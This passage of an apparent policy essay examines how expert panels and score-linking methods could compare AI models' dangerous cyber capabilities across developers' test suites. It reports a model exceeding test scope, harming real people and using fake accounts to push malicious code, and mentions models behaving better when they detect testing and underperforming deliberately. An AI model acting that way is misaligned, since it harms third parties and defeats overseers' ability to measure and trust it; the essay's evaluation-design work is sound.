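| 2 | Exploit known flaws in ordinary software with less time or skill | Turning a published flaw into a working exploit |
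| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary systems, with an expert correcting mistakes | Breaking into a small company's test network with occasional hints |
| 4 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Attacking the current versions of several major browsers |

The descriptions aren't tied to a particular test, so judges can apply them to evidence from any suite. But two judges may disagree about what counts as a well-protected system. English examiners also found it hard to agree on standards and state them explicitly, so the panel needs example work for each level. One English review recommended using scripts (all the work on which a pupil is graded) that examiners had agreed on closely.

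The judges then practise by rating the same few files, comparing their ratings, agreeing how the descriptions apply to the difficult cases and recording their decisions. English moderators and teachers held trial marking sessions of this kind. A 1992 study of four local education authorities found that moderators had been trained before the tests took place, so the training had not prepared them for many of the problems that came up. An AI panel should therefore practise on real files from each suite.

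The same study found that teachers tended to judge pupils against what was normal in their own classes, even when they were supposed to apply fixed criteria. Experts who work daily with the strongest AI models could make a similar mistake. They may consider a working exploit for a known flaw unremarkable and put it in level 1, although it would greatly help someone who couldn't have written it.

### Rating the work

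After training, the judges rate files from all the suites without knowing which developer or model produced them. Each file might contain the tasks, the computing budget, the success rates and transcripts of some attempts.

The panel should choose the transcripts itself or draw them at random, because an AI developer that wanted its model to look harmless could send mostly failed attempts. In England, where moderators re-marked a sample of each teacher's scripts, one recommendation was similarly that the teacher should not pick the sample. A teacher who picked it could mark those few scripts too severely, and the moderator would then raise the grades of the whole class.

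Some English moderators could see the teacher's grades and comments while they re-marked the work. Burton and Linn mention this as a question that nobody had yet explored. A panel would be prudent to hide the developer's conclusions and total scores from the judges until they have given their own ratings. It probably can't hide everything, because an experienced judge will often recognise a suite from its task format.

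Judges also need a rule for uneven results. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, scored near-perfectly on Firefox exploits but very low on open-source projects. English examiners had the same difficulty with pupils who did well on one task and badly on another. Some studies could have avoided it by selecting only consistent pupils, but those pupils would not have been typical. For dangerous capabilities, the panel should probably rate the best performance that the model can repeat, since an attacker can choose the kind of task the model does well.

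### Measuring agreement

An English scheme from the 1970s set limits on three kinds of disagreement between a teacher and a moderator. Suppose a teacher gives five pupils marks of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40. The table shows three ways in which a moderator might disagree:

| Moderator's marks for the same pupils | Difference from the teacher's marks |
|---|---|
| 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 | Average 10 points lower |
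| 65, 62, 60, 58, 55 | Same average, but a range of 10 points instead of 40 |
| 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | Same average and range, but the opposite order |

If any of the three differences exceeded its limit, a second moderator looked at the scripts. Subtracting 10 from all the teacher's marks corrects the first difference. No such adjustment can correct the third, because the teacher and the moderator disagree about which work is better. The limits were partly arbitrary, and the scheme's designers justified them as acceptable in practice.

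With only a few levels, judges will often agree by chance. Suppose two judges each put 4 of 40 files in level 1, 24 in level 2 and 12 in level 3, and they agree on 30 files, or 75%. Random ratings in the same proportions would agree on 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.3² = 46% of the files. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.54

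The judges have therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is less impressive than 75% sounds.

The judges then discuss the files they rated differently and may change their ratings. English examiners' standards often moved closer together during these exercises. Sometimes this happens because one judge noticed something the others missed, and sometimes because junior members defer to senior ones. The panel should publish the ratings from before and after the discussion.

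Finally, the panel adjusts the results. In early English schemes, a moderator could raise or lower all of a teacher's grades. An AI panel would change the level a developer had claimed for its model, not the test score. Someone also has to check the panel. Burton and Linn observe that the schemes that gave moderators the most power generally did the least to verify their judgements.

### How well examiners from different boards agreed

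Comparing AI developers most resembles cross-moderation, as it was known in England, in which examiners from each exam board judged scripts from the other boards. Critics complained that it lacked rigour and rarely produced conclusive results. One difficulty was deciding whether examiners should apply their own standard, their board's or that of the board that had set the paper.

Johnson and Cohen tried to improve the method in a 1983 study, which Burton and Linn describe in detail. Examiners from three boards graded one another's scripts in physics, mathematics and French. They graded one set on first impression and a matching set after marking it in full. Johnson and Cohen asked the examiners to keep in mind the qualities that the board behind each paper valued. Examiners in earlier studies had been told to use their own board's standards and had tended to be too severe.

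The examiners in the 1983 study were neither severe nor lenient overall. Those from the same board differed from one another about as much as they differed from the other boards' examiners, so there was no sign that each board's examiners shared a bias. In physics and mathematics, the results were reliable enough to show that the boards' standards differed, but in French they were too inconsistent to support any conclusion. This was probably because judging a foreign language is more subjective, the boards weighted parts of the examination differently, and some evidence, such as the oral test, was missing.

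Marking the scripts in full improved reliability only modestly, so Johnson and Cohen thought it probably wasn't worth the time. They recommended extending a trial to all the boards if its reliability exceeded 0.7. That threshold is fairly low for deciding about a single AI model. If the ratings of a group of models had a standard deviation of one level, a reliability of 0.7 would mean a typical error of √0.3, or about 0.55 levels.

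Cyber evidence resembles physics in that an exploit either works or fails. It is closer to French in other ways, because developers give different weight to different skills and a panel may never see the most sensitive results.

### Choosing the stronger of two files

Judges can also compare files in pairs and say which shows more of the quality being assessed. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory of this method, called comparative judgement, in the 1920s. A severe judge who rates everything one level too low can still pick the stronger file in each pair, so differences in severity matter much less.

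A common formula for the results is the one-parameter IRT model with a second file in place of the task:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

Suppose the panel has an example file exactly on the border between levels 3 and 4. Judges compare it with the new model's file 20 times and prefer the new model's file 5 times. This places the new model ln(5/15) = −1.1 logits from the border, with a standard error of 1/√(20 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.5. The 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to −0.1, so the model is probably in level 3 but may be very close to level 4. This assumes that the 20 comparisons are independent, which they would not be if the same few judges made all of them.

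Judges don't have to compare every possible pair. Forty files form 780 pairs, but the model can estimate the strength of all 40 from 300 comparisons, with each file appearing in 15.

Similarly, English boards moved towards ranking batches of scripts because it took less time than grading them. Ranking alone could not show how far apart two boards' standards were. The formula above gives a distance, but it measures how consistently judges prefer one file, not how much more harm the stronger model could do. A small difference that every judge notices will look large on this scale. Without example files on the borders between levels, the panel would know only the order of the models, not whether any had reached a dangerous level.

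### Why developers' thresholds are not a shared standard

AI developers already write descriptions of dangerous capability levels, and a panel could in principle use one of these as its standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At this level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier judged that Astra might reach this level, and concluded that it had after gathering more evidence.

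Other developers treated cyber risk differently. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model reached the cyber threshold if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's 2025 policy set formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for cyberattacks, which it treated as a risk to investigate.

These descriptions differ too much to serve as one standard. A model that helped thousands of unskilled criminals carry out ordinary attacks might cause severe additional harm without finding an unknown flaw, so it could cross Google DeepMind's threshold but remain below OpenAI's Critical level. Judges would also need different evidence for each description. Test results can show whether a model finds flaws unaided, but estimating harm requires assumptions about who would use the model and how quickly defenders would respond.

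Developers also change the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In the same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework that contains its Critical level. A panel would need its own descriptions, which no developer could revise while judges were using them.

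A developer that compares its model with its own threshold is applying its own description to its own evidence, which is not moderation, however carefully it is done. OpenAI's decision about Astra is fairly credible because it obliged the company to adopt stronger safeguards. A finding that a model is below the threshold deserves more scrutiny because it spares the developer that obligation. Neither finding shows how the model compares with another developer's. To compare the two models, the same judges would have to apply one description to evidence from both developers.

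### An outside review of one developer

METR, the group behind the time-horizon measure, has gone further than most outsiders in judging a developer's evidence. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

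Their best guess in October 2026 was that the risk had indeed been low in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

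The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

This was expert judgement on one developer's argument, and Anthropic had chosen both the claims and the evidence. The reviewers could not say whether OpenAI's models posed more or less risk, because they had no similar report from OpenAI. Their reasoning would still be useful to a panel. If the risk is low mainly because models lack certain abilities, the conclusion may no longer hold when the next model gains them, and a panel that recorded only "low risk" would leave out that warning.

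In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This time the reviewers had access to extensive non-public data, yet they and Anthropic still disagreed about how to apply the threshold's description. Example work and trial ratings are meant to reduce this kind of disagreement.

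Outside reviews can also lead a developer to revise its claims. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. This process resembles the last steps of moderation, but with one developer instead of several.

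### Two assessments of one incident

Government institutes come closer to social moderation because they test models from several developers. When the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, the same experts could compare it with American and Chinese models on the same simulated network attack. However, they were comparing results from shared tests, while a social moderation panel would have to judge evidence from developers that used different tests.

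The UK institute and Anthropic have also published separate assessments of the same behaviour. In one of the institute's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Its usual cyber safeguards were off and it had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

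XenoSpectrum reports that both assessments found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, their better results don't show how they would behave outside a test.

The incident concerned a model's behaviour, not its skill, but judges can disagree in the same way about capability. Two judges may agree that one model did worse than another on a cyber suite, but the first judge may attribute this to weaker skills and the second to refusals or deliberate underperformance. They would then place the model at different levels. A panel should ask judges for their reasons as well as their ratings, because a majority vote would hide such disagreements.

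OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised transparency and accountability frameworks across developers, and for stronger public institutions that evaluate models before release. Harmonised frameworks could give judges a common description to start from, though OpenAI has an interest in what it says.

### Objections to relying on experts

High agreement among judges can't rule out a bias they all share. People who study dangerous AI capabilities form a small community, read the same papers and may share assumptions. In biology, for instance, they might give too much weight to written protocols, though help with a written plan may not carry over to laboratory work. Including specialists from outside AI would help, and English reviewers suggested outside subject experts partly because they would make the exercise more credible. The panel could also mix in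 files on older models for which uplift studies exist, and check whether its ratings match what people managed to do with those models.

Unequal access is harder to deal with. METR received different material for each of its reviews of Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. In October 2026 the reviewers had one internal report, and in November they had much more. The differences between developers could be larger. A judge who gets full transcripts from one company and a two-page summary from another might well rate the second model as less dangerous because there is less to read. The panel could require a minimum set of evidence from every developer and, where evidence is missing, assign the highest danger level that remains possible, which would give developers a reason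 to disclose more.

Secrecy also makes judgements hard to check. METR freely published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are but doesn't let them repeat the judgement. A second panel with the same access could repeat it, at least for a sample of the files.

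Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more generally that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement. She points out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Her objection is very strong for that danger but somewhat weaker for cyber skill, where a judge can run an exploit and see whether it works. Social moderation would also produce the standardised claims she finds missing, if the panel published its descriptions, ratings and reasons.

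The remaining objection is that interested parties can put pressure on the judges. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely connected to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed giving evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

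METR's reviews contain real criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that METR can resist pressure. However, criticism does a developer little harm as long as the reviewer still concludes that the risk is low. A panel could resist pressure better if a regulator appointed and paid the judges, developers could not veto its findings, and the law guaranteed its access. It would not need the power to stop a release, because it would only classify the evidence and the regulator would make the decision.

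### A panel for suites X and Y

For the invented suites, a government institute could appoint eight judges from security companies, universities and its own staff. Developers' employees could answer technical questions but would not rate any files. The institute would prepare two files for each of the 20 common models, one from suite X and one from suite Y. All the files would have the same layout and omit names and total scores.

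If three judges read each of the 40 files, the panel would do 120 readings, or 15 per judge. At half a day per file, each judge would need about seven and a half working days. Johnson and Cohen expected examiners to grade 40 to 50 scripts from each board in three days, but a pupil's script is much shorter than the transcripts of a long cyberattack. The institute should arrange the files so that every pair of judges has some in common, because it could not otherwise tell a severe judge from one who happened to get files from weak models.

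The common models also provide a check on the panel. Each has two files, and if the suites test similar skills, the judges should usually place both at the same level. Suppose 15 of the 20 pairs match, and the file from X gets the higher level in the other five. If neither suite had an advantage, the same suite would get the higher level in all five only about 6% of the time. The judges would then reread the files from those five models to see whether they had been more generous to X or whether its tasks had allowed the models to do more.

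All eight judges would read the new model's file, since the regulator's decision depends on it. They would first rate it separately against the level descriptions, then compare it with the example files at the borders between levels. If at least two judges still put it in level 4 after the discussion, a cautious regulator could investigate it as a possible level 4 model, even if the majority disagreed.

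Repeating all this for every new model would be expensive. Burton and Linn conclude that neither inspection nor statistics would be enough alone, and favour using statistics to decide what to inspect. English vocational colleges were already doing this. In 1991, 8.3% of classes had grades outside the range predicted from their students' other results, and advisers visited the colleges to find out why. They attributed 59% of these cases to grading standards that were out of line and 26% to the quality of the course. The other 15% were errors of prediction or had no explanation. An institute could run every model on a common benchmark and call the full panel only when a developer's claimed level was far from the level predicted by the model's benchmark score, or when a model was near a border between levels.

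The regulator who has only worked with suite Y would then get a level and a list of other models in that level, including some judged on evidence from Y. Sharing a level does not make their scores equivalent. Level 3 might include models that scored 60 to 85 on X and models that scored 35 to 60 on Y, so a 70 on X and a 45 on Y could both belong there without corresponding to each other. The panel could report: "On the evidence from suite X, we place the new model in level 3: it could help an attacker find and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary systems, with an expert correcting mistakes. Before discussion, six judges chose level 3 and two chose level 4. One of the two still prefers level 4, because the model recovered from most of its mistakes without help. We have not converted its score of 70 into a score on suite Y."

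## How to tell whether a link holds

A linking formula converts the new model's 70 on suite X into a score on suite Y whether or not the two suites belong together. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* quotes Dorans and Holland's remark that the data rarely contain any sign that a link is inappropriate. The analyst therefore has to look for problems, in roughly this order:

| Check | What follows if the link fails it |
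|---|---|
| Do the suites have similar content and closely correlated scores? | The analyst can predict scores or compare standing, but can't equate or calibrate. |
| Do different groups of models give the same link? | The link applies only to models like those that supplied the data. |
| Are there enough common models, and does the choice of scale matter? | The analyst should report a range, not a single converted score. |
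| Does the link still work for new models? | The analyst needs new data. |

### How accurate the link has to be

The National Research Council advises anyone who develops a link to set a target for its accuracy, based on how people will use the results. One of its example targets is to place at least 95% of students on the correct side of a proficiency standard.

Overall accuracy can mislead when few models are dangerous, so a limit on the share of dangerous models missed is a better target. Suppose a regulator investigates models that score 50 or more on Y. If scores follow a bell curve, about 9% of models do. The matching score on X is about 77, and with a correlation of 0.8, this cut-off classifies 92% of models correctly. But calling every model safe would be correct 91% of the time, and the cut-off at 77 misses about 45% of the models that would reach 50 on Y. Lowering it to 59 reduces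 the missed share to about 7%, but the regulator then has to investigate a third of all models.

A study in Iowa shows how poorly a link can classify the highest scorers. Researchers linked the state's fourth-grade test to NAEP, the national survey, and compared the results of pupils who had taken both. The link was reasonably similar across types of community, but the two tests classified at least two thirds of the pupils at the advanced level differently.

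### Similar content and a high correlation

The first check begins with reading the tasks, because two suites labelled "cyber" may require different skills. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They labelled each benchmark, for example as "reasoning" or "refusal", based on what its creators said it measured.

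They first dropped eight benchmarks whose model rankings meant little. On four, the best model was barely ahead of the median. On the other four, scores depended on whether models gave their answers in the expected format. In bAbI, for example, the instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on those 52.

Among the remaining 48, safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed poorly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had rank correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks agreed well, but "reasoning" benchmarks agreed about as closely with "knowledge" benchmarks as with one another.

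Desai and colleagues also used item response theory to predict individual answers they had held back. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions based on one shared ability with predictions based on a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in accuracy from separate abilities |
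|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one needless refusal | 0.062 |

The large gain in the last row reflects the trade-off between the two kinds of refusal. The weak agreement among benchmarks that share a safety label may mean that some of them are poor, or that a word like "bias" covers several unrelated tendencies. In either case, a shared label does not justify linking their scores.

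Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks' scores about twice as strongly as a shared subject label. Agreement was especially high among benchmarks graded by an AI judge. If suites X and Y both used such a judge, part of their correlation of 0.8 might come from the kinds of answer the judge scores highly.

A benchmark's scores may also correlate most closely with tests of something it isn't meant to measure. BBQ is meant to measure social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

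The study did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on most capability tests. An analyst linking cyber suites should try to do so. Suppose X and Y each correlate at 0.85 with a measure of general capability. Among models of equal general capability, the correlation between X and Y would then be only

(0.8 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28

Most of the original 0.8 would reflect general capability, so a link based on it could fail for a model whose cyber skills are unusually strong or weak for its general ability. Long cyber tasks may also behave differently from the study's benchmarks, which included only tasks completed in a single exchange with the model.

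### How much one score reveals about the other

The reduction in uncertainty that Dorans used to judge the SAT–ACT link comes from the correlation r:

reduction = 1 − √(1 − r²)

The term √(1 − r²) is the typical error of a regression forecast, in standard deviations of Y. For the invented suites, the reduction is 1 − √(1 − 0.64), or 40%.

His minimum of 50% requires a correlation of about 0.87. He compares this to a test with a reliability of 0.75, whose typical error is half the standard deviation of its scores. Below 50%, he thinks one score is unlikely to be a good enough substitute for the other.

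Moses gives a version for scores converted by matching means and standard deviations, 1 − √(2(1 − r)):

| Correlation | Reduction with regression | Reduction with matched scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 37% |
| 0.87 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.92 | 61% | 60% |

The choice of method hardly matters at high correlations.

X and Y fail the 50% rule partly because Y is a noisy test. Measurement error alone limits the correlation to about 0.90 and the reduction to 56%. The National Research Council recommends also estimating what the correlation would be without measurement error. Here that estimate is 0.8/0.90, or 0.89. Longer suites would therefore help, though the skills may still differ somewhat.

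With only 20 common models, the true reduction could also be anywhere from 16% to 61%. Until there are more data, the analyst should use regression and report its margin of error.

The correlation should be calculated from the models the regulator wants to compare. Dorans points out that even another form of the SAT mathematics test would do little to distinguish between students who scored 750 or above. He accepts the resulting low correlation as an accurate description of what is possible in that group.

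### Whether different groups give the same link

The second check repeats the link for separate groups of models. Dorans and Holland summarise the differences at each score x in one number:

index = √(sum of weight × (group link − overall link)²) / SD_Y

The weights add up to 1 and can be each group's share of the models. In the invented example, ten proprietary and ten open-weight models each have a weight of 0.5. A score of 70 on X converts to 46.1 on Y among the proprietary models, 40.7 among the open-weight ones and 45 among all 20. The differences from the overall link are 1.1 and −4.3 points:

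√(0.5 × 1.1² + 0.5 × 4.3²) = 3.1 points

Dividing by Y's standard deviation of 15 gives 0.21. The index is larger towards both ends of the scale:

| Score on X | Proprietary link | Open-weight link | Overall link | Index in points | Index in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.8 | 18.4 | 15 | 6.9 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 25.9 | 29.6 | 30 | 2.9 | 0.19 |
| 70 | 46.1 | 40.7 | 45 | 3.1 | 0.21 |
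| 90 | 66.2 | 51.8 | 60 | 7.3 | 0.48 |

A second version of the index averages the squared differences over all the models' scores before taking the square root, which gives about 0.36 here. Moses reports the criticism that both versions can hide how far two groups differ from each other. At 90 on X, for example, the index is only half the gap between the two group links.

Testing programmes often compare the index with a "difference that matters", usually half a point on the reported scale, because a larger difference can change a rounded score. *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, edited by von Davier and Liu (2006), reports such comparisons for several American testing programmes. One study linked the multiple-choice sections of two years' calculus examinations, each taken by more than 145,000 students. Scores on the older form had a standard deviation of 10.66, so half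 a point was 0.047 standard deviations. The average index for men and women was between 0.026 and 0.028 under three linking methods, well below the half-point limit.

The men scored higher than the women by about 29% of a standard deviation on the questions common to both years. The link still held, because invariance requires only that the groups give the same link, even if their abilities differ. For one of the three methods, the index exceeded the limit near the top of the scale, but so few students scored there that the average barely changed. For dangerous capabilities, the analyst should check the index near the danger threshold, where there may also be few models.

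Half a point on Y is only 0.03 standard deviations, so the invented suites fail this test badly. But a regulator has little reason to care about rounding, so a more useful test is whether the choice of group changes a decision. If the threshold on Y is 50, it does for a model that scores 80 on X, and the regulator should test such a model on Y.

### Whether the difference could be chance

With ten models per group and a correlation of 0.8 within each, the difference between the two links at 70 on X has a standard error of about 5.4 points, which is as large as the difference. At 90, the difference is 14 points and its standard error is about 9. Using about 40 unrelated models per group would halve these standard errors.

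von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008), in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, show that uncertainty can remain even with thousands of people. They examined two forms of a professional licensing test, each taken by about 5,400 people. The index for men and women was below the difference that matters at every score. But at most scores the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was above that limit, which casts some doubt on the link's invariance. By this standard, 20 AI models can't show that a link is invariant. An analyst who finds no significant difference between the groups should say that the check was too weak to settle the matter.

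Some evidence suggests that the problem affects cyber tests. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of open-weight and closed models. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released 4.3 months earlier. Open-weight models trailed by somewhat more in long simulated attacks. A link from the narrow tests to the simulated attacks, estimated from closed models, would therefore probably overrate open-weight models on the attacks.

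Analysts with results for each task can look for the source of such differences. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) did this with 81 models' responses to 398 requests from HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They sorted 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse, then compared the two developers' models within each band. They also simulated 5,000 datasets in which the developer had no effect, to see how large a difference chance alone could produce.

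Models from the two developers still behaved differently on a handful of requests. Most of these differences disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. The overall score probably combined several tendencies, although real differences between the developers remain possible. An analyst who found similar differences in a cyber suite could match models separately on web and network skills. If the differences then disappeared, two narrower links would be better than one broad one.

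### Enough models and a suitable scale

The third check is how much the link depends on the particular models and on how the analyst expresses their scores. Costa tested both with small sets of models that had taken both tests. For the seven models tested on both versions of METR's time-horizon test, the slope was 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that every model's score changed by the same factor. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.13 to 1.28, so no single model accounted for the slope being above 1.

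Costa also compared six models' scores on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope depended on the scale:

| Scale for the scores | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.98 |
| Probit (based on the bell curve) | 1.04 |
| Percentage points | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

For example, suppose one model scores 80% on an old test and 60% on a new one, and a better model scores 90% and 77%. The better model's odds of success are about 2.25 times as high on both tests, so the slope in log-odds is 1. In percentage points, it gains 10 on the old test and 17 on the new one, so the slope is 1.7. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different forecasts for models outside the range of the data.

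The linear link between suites X and Y converts 50 on X to 30 on Y, and 70 to 45. It converts 90 to 60, but a straight line in log-odds through the same two points converts 90 to about 70. If the danger threshold on Y were 65, the choice of scale would determine whether the strongest model crossed it.

Log-odds and probit scales suit percentages because they can't produce scores below 0 or above 100. Costa warns that this alone doesn't make either scale right. An analyst can fit each version to the weaker models and see which better predicts the stronger ones. If there are too few models for that, the analyst should report both results.

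Six models are also too few to confirm that a slope is 1. The log-odds slope of 0.98 is close to 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16. If the true slope were 0.98, a study of this size would have only a 6% chance of detecting the difference from 1.

Costa's estimate that 23 to 31 common models would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% error assumes that the additional models would be as widely spread, and fit the line as closely, as those already tested. The METR results fit very closely, with a correlation of about 0.99. Suites X and Y are much less alike. For a link that matches means and standard deviations, the slope's relative standard error is roughly

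√((1 − r²) / n)

With a correlation of 0.8 and 20 models, that is about 13%. An 80% chance of detecting a 10% error would take around 280 unrelated models, far more than anyone is likely to run on two private suites. Making the suites more alike and more reliable would help more than adding a few models.

Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact. Errors in those scores usually make an estimated slope too shallow, so METR's true slope may be somewhat steeper than 1.206. An analyst could correct for this using repeated runs of both tests.

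### When test takers prepare for one of the tests

A link that passes the first three checks can still fail later, especially once a test has consequences. The National Research Council suggests that this happened in Kentucky and North Carolina, where lessons came to match the state tests but not NAEP, which had no consequences for schools. A link made when a state introduced rewards or penalties would later have overestimated how well pupils would do on NAEP.

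Connecticut had a similar problem when the link between its mathematics test and a commercial one changed somewhat over two years. The researchers expected the tests to keep diverging because teachers were following the state's standards, which the state test matched more closely than the commercial test did.

AI developers can change a link much faster by training models on tasks like those in one suite. Suppose this training raises the new model's score on X from 70 to 85 but doesn't affect its skill on Y. The old link would then convert its score to 56 instead of 45, which would overstate the danger.

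The opposite error, where the link understates a model's capability, is worse. A developer could train the model to refuse tasks that resemble those in X, lowering its score on X to 55. The link would convert this to 34 on Y, although the model could still score 45. If the threshold on Y were 40, the regulator would miss a model that can exceed it.

### When developers choose the test

California's abandoned plan would have let school districts pick the linked test that suited them best. A similar choice would distort AI results even if every link were right on average. Suppose three suites are linked to Y, each with a typical error of 9.5 points, and a developer reports only the lowest converted score. If the errors are independent, that score will be about 8 points too low on average, so a model that would score 45 on Y would appear to score about 37.

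Selective reporting can also make a model look more capable. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 compared less well with leading American models on several tests that DeepSeek's report left out, including CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking test, and PortBench, a software test with private tasks. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek chose its benchmarks to make the model look better. But a regulator should name the test suite before a developer sees any results, and require the developer to report every suite it ran.

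### When to estimate the link again

Changes in the testing software or the grading can also break a link. Costa cites research in which the same responses received different scores when a different AI judge graded them. An institute can detect such changes by keeping a few old models and rerunning them on both suites. The models' weights haven't changed, so a shift larger than the normal variation between runs must come from the test. The SAT programme has done a similar check by giving students an old form again and comparing the new score conversion with the earlier one.

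The institute has to run new models on both suites to find out whether developers have started training for one of them, because results from old models can't show this. If it tests five unrelated new models, each with a forecast error of about 9.7 points, their average error should be within about 9 points of zero. A larger average would be a strong reason to replace the link. If all five models came from developers that trained for X, a new link estimated from them might still fail for other developers' models.

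The institute should repeat this check with every new generation of models, and sooner if a developer revises a suite, a suite's tasks leak, a law attaches penalties to the scores, or a new model scores above all the common models. Until it has new results, the institute should stop converting scores for the affected models and run those models on suite Y instead.
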